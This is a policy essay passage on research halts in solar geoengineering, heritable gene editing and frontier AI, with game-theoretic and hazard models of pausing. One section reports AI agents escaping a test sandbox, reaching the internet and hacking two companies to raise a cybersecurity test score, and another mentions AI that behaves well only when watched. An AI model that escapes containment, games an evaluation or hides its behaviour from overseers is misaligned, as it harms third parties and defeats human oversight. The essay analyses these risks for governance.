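Researchers on SPICE, a British project, planned to test their equipment by pumping about 150 liters of water up a hose to a balloon one kilometer above the ground. The water would have had no effect on the climate. They canceled the test in 2012 after criticism from campaigners and concerns about a patent application connected with the project, but continued their computer and laboratory work.

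Researchers on Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of material such as chalk dust from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. In 2021 they called off a flight in Sweden, meant only to test the equipment, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

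These cases are good evidence that small experiments don't automatically lead to larger ones, and they show that opponents can stop research that poses almost no physical risk. But they don't show that anyone could stop a project once it had a fleet of aircraft. Reflective accepts that its 25,000-tonne experiment would need aircraft and ground facilities close to those needed for deployment, and that a decision to run it would probably mean people were seriously considering use.

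ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations that offer some support for the fear of a gradual slide. Thirty-five academics, policy experts and others played governments and other groups negotiating rules for aerosol injection. They did not reach agreement in any of the three. Players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Real governments might behave differently, but it would be sensible to define that line before anyone has a large program to defend.

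The evidence that research weakens emission cuts is also limited. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says people have typically seen geoengineering as a way to deter such cuts. But in an experiment published in 2016, Christine Merk and her colleagues found that people in Germany who were told about aerosol injection paid to offset more carbon emissions than those who weren't. Learning about the method may have made climate change seem more alarming. This is reassuring about individuals, but it is weak evidence of how oil companies or governments looking for a reason to delay would respond.

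Even a small effect on emissions could matter. Suppose the prospect of aerosols leads governments to allow an extra 0.3°C of warming, and there is a 50% chance that they prove usable and cool the planet by 1°C. On average the world ends up 0.2°C cooler, but if aerosols fail, it is 0.3°C hotter than it would have been. People who are especially worried about the worst outcomes could reasonably oppose this gamble.

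### Where matters stand in 2026

In December 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering to offset warming. They would allow research under strict rules and have the evidence reviewed every five to ten years. Their approach would keep more options open than the non-use agreement.

Britain is already funding research of this kind through ARIA, whose £56.8 million program on cooling methods includes small outdoor experiments and research on who should make decisions. One project announced in 2025 would use a balloon to expose tiny samples of mineral dust to the stratosphere and then bring them back, so researchers could learn about the materials without releasing anything.

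In the United States, Tennessee banned releasing substances to change the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believe the conspiracy theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. The bans may stop harmless local experiments, but they can't protect residents from a solar geoengineering program elsewhere, because the droplets it put in the stratosphere would spread around the world.

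Private companies are pursuing solar geoengineering before governments have agreed on it. Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). That is about the lowest estimate of what Reflective's entire phase of small experiments would cost. Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" for releasing sulfur dioxide from balloons, has much less funding. It has 13 months of cash left (Kloosterman, 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*). SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* classes the Make Sunsets releases as non-scientific and lists the purpose of Stardust's outdoor work as undisclosed.

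Private funding strengthens the case for public rules. A company that sells cooling has little reason to look for a decline in rainfall thousands of kilometers away, and independent researchers can't check its claims if it keeps its tests secret.

The field is becoming more open. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Iceland in October 2026, and Heatmap News found that they were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

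### The risk of unchecked warming

Without solar geoengineering, the world still faces a serious and partly unpredictable danger. The United Nations Environment Programme expects warming to pass 1.5°C in the coming years and perhaps peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century, according to Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*. Some possible harms, such as the loss of large ice sheets, would be practically irreversible.

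Suppose, using invented numbers, that aerosols would remove 60% of the damage from warming but might also have serious side effects that cause 500 units of damage.

| | Moderate warming | Severe warming |
|---|---|---|
| No aerosols | −100 | −1,000 |
| Aerosols without serious side effects | −40 | −400 |
| Aerosols with serious side effects | −540 | −900 |

Maximin favors using aerosols here, because the worst outcome is −900 with them and −1,000 without them. Minimax regret favors them too. If the harm from side effects is 700 instead, both rules favor a halt. Nobody knows the harm that precisely, so worst-case reasoning doesn't settle whether to use aerosols.

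On an expected-value calculation, if severe warming has a 10% chance, aerosols are worthwhile only if the chance of serious side effects is below about 23%. If severe warming has a 50% chance, the limit rises to 66%. A halt on deployment could therefore be justified today but not in 2050 if severe warming became more likely, even if people learned nothing more about the side effects. Faster emission cuts would strengthen the case for a halt by making severe warming less likely.

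Starting late would make it harder to scale up slowly. Keeping warming at 1.5°C when it would otherwise peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C requires 0.7°C to 2.1°C of cooling. A program that added 0.2°C of cooling per decade would take 35 to 105 years to reach that level, and just as long to phase out at the same rate if greenhouse gas levels stayed high. That would be too slow for an emergency, so a government facing deadly heat and failing harvests would probably want to cool faster, which would leave less time to discover side effects.

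This is a good reason to halt deployment now but allow small outdoor experiments. Ten-tonne releases pose almost no risk and could improve the models that a future government would have to rely on. It would be sensible to require an international decision for the 25,000-tonne experiment because, although its physical risk would still be small, it would give those running it a substantial ability to deploy. If governments banned the small experiments as well, they might still use aerosols in a crisis, with less idea of what would happen.

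## Whether a halt can hold and end: germline editing and frontier AI

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that people will obey a halt while it lasts and lift it once it has served its purpose, but neither is certain. If only careful people obey a halt, they may leave the technology to careless ones. If nobody knows how to end the halt, people may lose the technology's benefits for good. In either case, letting the technology proceed under supervision might have been better.

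Partial compliance with a halt does the most damage when the risk depends on who develops the technology first. Suppose ten laboratories have an equal chance of being first to build something whose first use could be disastrous. Nine are careful and would run a 1% risk of disaster if they were first, while the tenth would run a 10% risk. Without a halt, the overall risk is 1.9%. If the nine careful laboratories stop and the tenth continues until it succeeds, the risk rises to 10%. Partial compliance does much less damage when harm grows with exposure. If nine out of ten similar companies stop selling a dangerous pesticide, most of the harm stops.

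Whether people comply seems to depend mainly on five things:

- How many people or organizations could break the halt. If each has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 86% for three and 0.6% for a hundred.
- Whether anyone else would notice.
- Whether someone controls an input they need, as the NIH controlled most of the money for recombinant DNA research in 1974.
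- How much they would gain by breaking it.
- Whether the halt has a stated condition for ending, since people wait more willingly if they know what they are waiting for.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in ways that the resulting children can pass on. CRISPR–Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier. In early 2015, two groups of scientists published papers in *Nature* and *Science* asking colleagues not to use the tool to start pregnancies. They modelled this request on the recombinant DNA moratorium, which some of them had led (Guttinger 2017, *Trust in Science*). Laboratory research on embryos could continue.

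In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to avoid passing it on. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and his university dismissed him. A third edited child had been born by the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

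The 2015 calls for a halt could do little to stop someone like He Jiankui. Thousands of fertility clinics could try the same thing, the materials are cheap, and outsiders learned about the twins only after they were born. The conditions for going ahead were also vague enough that he could decide for himself whether he had met them. To support his work, he cited a 2017 report by the U.S. National Academies, which had said that trials might be permissible under strict conditions.

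The scientists who called for a moratorium on germline editing in 2019 proposed that, after an initial fixed period, a country that wanted to allow a particular use would first announce it and spend perhaps two years consulting others. Governments never turned the proposal into a treaty. In May 2025, three organizations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members mostly treat existing patients, so the halt would have little effect on their work, but another scandal could damage it badly.

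Interest in the technology has grown since then. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes embryo research with base editing, a newer method that often works better than earlier forms of CRISPR. Some countries are reconsidering their rules. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that the country's health research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and that a national dialogue on the subject began in October 2026. That same month, *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reported that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international standards with credible oversight.

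### When no safe test can end the halt

Guttinger argues that the recombinant DNA strategy can't work for heritable editing. That strategy was to contain the organisms, then test them in containment to find out whether they were dangerous. Airlines' ban on phones during take-off ended in much the same way, after manufacturers tested the devices in empty planes on the ground, where they couldn't cause a crash.

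An edited embryo is easy to contain because it can't survive or spread its DNA unless someone implants it. Scientists can also check in the laboratory whether CRISPR cut the DNA in the wrong place, since any such error happens soon after the injection. But even a perfectly accurate edit might cause disease at age forty. To rule that out, scientists would have to implant the embryo, which the halt forbids, and follow the resulting person through life.

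If the moratorium can end only when germline editing is "proven safe", it is a ban in practice. A ten-year limit doesn't solve the problem, because ten more years of embryo research would reveal nothing about the effects of editing in middle age. Even if a hundred edited children grew up healthy, the risk of serious harm to each could still be as high as 3% under the 3/*n* rule.

Guttinger probably understates how much people can learn safely, though. Many proposed edits would replace a rare disease-causing variant with the version that nearly everyone else has, and that version's effects can already be observed in billions of people. Patients who receive gene editing as adults can also provide some evidence about its long-term effects. A realistic condition would require very accurate editing, a well-understood target and no other way to have a healthy child.

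Few couples meet the last part of that condition, because most can test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. But more couples may meet it in the future. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients who receive gene-editing treatments can still pass on their mutations. If two people with sickle cell disease both get treatment and have children together, every embryo will have the disease, so testing can't find an unaffected one.

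An inherited edit also spreads more slowly than a virus. If ten people carry one copy of an edited gene and each have two children, about ten of those children will carry it. Harm therefore grows with the number of people edited, which favors a few closely monitored births over a permanent ban once the editing is accurate enough. But mistakes are difficult to reverse. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular methods of reversing edits weaken the case for prohibition. Reversal would help descendants, but it might come too late for a person whose organs had already developed with the error.

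A halt can also continue because nobody has to decide whether it should. Since late 2015, the U.S. Congress has repeatedly renewed a budget rule that stops regulators from considering trials of heritable editing. Congress could require a review of the evidence before each renewal, which would cost very little.

### The case for a long halt on superintelligence

AI development has far fewer leading actors than fertility medicine, and they need expensive equipment that is hard to hide. But they could also gain far more by breaking a halt.

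*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for a halt that could last decades. Developers don't write an AI system's goals by hand, and nobody can reliably say how a system will behave in situations unlike its training. Nobody can predict when systems will become dangerous either. If a system became able to take control permanently, people could not correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely.

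The proposal would have the United States and China lead a coalition that controls the necessary computing power. The coalition would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more than 16 top AI chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

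These limits would gradually stop working if research continued, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After just over four years, a run of 10²² calculations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and developers wouldn't need approval for runs below 10²². The plan therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think it is enforceable, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

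One serious objection is that a system for tracking chips and interviewing researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence might give a handful of people unrivalled power, which would be worse. That may be right if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off, the surveillance would have to last a long time for little benefit.

The conditions for lifting the halt include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend), a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are reasonable, but they share a difficulty with the condition for germline editing. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, so success with weaker ones can't fully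 show that the next step is safe, and anyone who lifted the halt would have to accept incomplete evidence.

### When stopping serves a state's own interest

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Critics conclude that every country will keep racing, even if all would be better off stopping. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a simple game to show that this doesn't always follow.

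In their game, two states each choose either to race or to pause and maximize safety. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the other gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the AI, which lowers both states' payoffs by *C*. A bigger lead makes a state more likely to win, but the lead has less effect if people are unsure how to build superintelligence.

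In one case of the model, two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and there is fairly little uncertainty (0.1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance to 82% and is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is 0.57 when *C* is 1, so the state should race, but 0.45 when *C* is 2, so it should pause.

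More generally, if *q* is a state's chance of losing when both do the same thing, it should pause:

- if the rival also pauses, when *C* is at least 5.18*Wq* − 1
- even if the rival races, when *C* is at least 19.7*Wq* − 1

The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone will probably lose and still face the danger from its rival's AI. The formulas give these outcomes when the winner takes everything:

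| Stable outcome | *C* if the states are even | *C* if the leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, rival races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Negotiation matters most in the third row. Both states would rather pause together than race, but each will race if it expects the other to, so reliable inspections could change the outcome. Inspections can't change it in the second row, because the weaker state wants to race even when it is certain that the leader has stopped.

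Doubling the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence lowers the two limits for evenly matched states, from 1.6 to about 0.8 and from 8.9 to about 2.2. This suggests that a halt is easier to agree on early, before anyone is confident of winning.

This game assumes that a "pause" still ends with one state winning, and without risk, which makes pausing look very attractive. Suppose instead that the halt never ended, and that both states valued the stalemate no more than a safe loss in a winner-takes-all race. Each would then break the halt unless *C* exceeded about 5.7, compared with 1.6 for evenly matched states in the original game. A believable way to end a halt can therefore make people more likely to obey it.

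Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control as very harmful, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is less encouraging for supporters of a halt. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

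### The break-in at Hugging Face

Slowing down to test each system is an alternative to a long halt, but it works only if the tests don't cause the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that society might need slower AI development to prepare for new abilities.

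The break-in is strong evidence that a leading company can't always keep its tests contained. Biologists could study recombinant DNA in weakened bacteria, but testing how well an AI can hack requires an AI that hacks well, which makes the test more like a gain-of-function experiment. The break-in also gave a warning while the damage was still limited, as staging is supposed to do. That is reassuring about these agents, but not about much more capable ones, whose first escape might be harder to notice or stop.

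### Slowing down without stopping

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would be for slowing down if that ever became necessary. The request is fairly modest and makes sense even for people who think AI is safe now, because inspection systems take years to build.

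Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, as well as limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

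Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and the wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company has also delayed its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026).

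If a company would otherwise finish a new generation of models every 180 days, a full 14-day stop would slow it by about 7%, and a 90-day stop by a third. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could keep working without the new model. Two weeks may be enough to catch an obvious fault, but probably not to learn much about a system that behaves well while people are watching.

### The case for continuing

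Opponents of a slowdown often make the argument about China. They can also point to the deaths and lost growth that Bostrom and Jones try to count. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) calls for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. On this view, governments should respond to specific harms while development continues.

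Some critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when he called for a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside his company.

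The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments can protect large companies, because small ones must pay for them out of much less revenue. A waiting period that applies only to the most advanced models does nearly the opposite, since it holds back the leaders while others catch up. A company's motives are a good reason to let someone else write the rules and judge whether companies have met them, but they don't show whether its warnings are true.

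### Promising both safety and speed

Supporters of pacing usually want to limit the danger without losing the lead to a rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a government can promise both only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is.

Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. A company divides its computing power between customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. The hazard is the rate at which a permanent loss of control could happen:

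hazard = (danger from operating the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Slowing down spreads the danger from advancing over more months without reducing the total, and it leaves people exposed to existing models for longer. Extra time therefore helps mainly if researchers use it to make AI safer.

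The government makes two promises. It caps the monthly hazard, and it sets a deadline that limits how late each level of ability can arrive. Gan's main example uses these figures:

- Without safety research, the hazard from operating the final model would be 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would take about 11 days on average.
- The cap is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.
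- Safety research must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
- With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
- Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay, which makes 30 in total.

On these figures, the government can keep both promises. But if safety research were half as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 34 months and the government would have to break one of them. To keep both, research must be at least 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30). If a rival were close enough that the government could allow only six months of delay, that minimum would rise to 72%.

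Meeting that minimum isn't quite enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop the AI. In Gan's plan, which works at 69%, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in Gan's main full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they get nothing for the first 30 months, which would be very hard for a company or a government to accept. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, seven and a half months of it at the start is enough, and the loss falls to about 4%.

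Gan says these inputs are judgments rather than measurements, mostly taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Many experts put the risk well below 75%, and surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan finds that a lower figure leaves the required productivity unchanged, but only because he lowers the cap in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the cap stayed at 0.0492, the required productivity would fall from 57% to about 21% of the assumed level.

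The 8% also depends on the company following the plan and on outsiders being able to measure a monthly risk that nobody has measured yet. Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones, which is encouraging, but Gan points out that this doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on. A government that can't rule out very low productivity should decide in advance whether it would exceed the cap or miss the deadline, because by the time it finds out, it will be under great pressure from its rivals.
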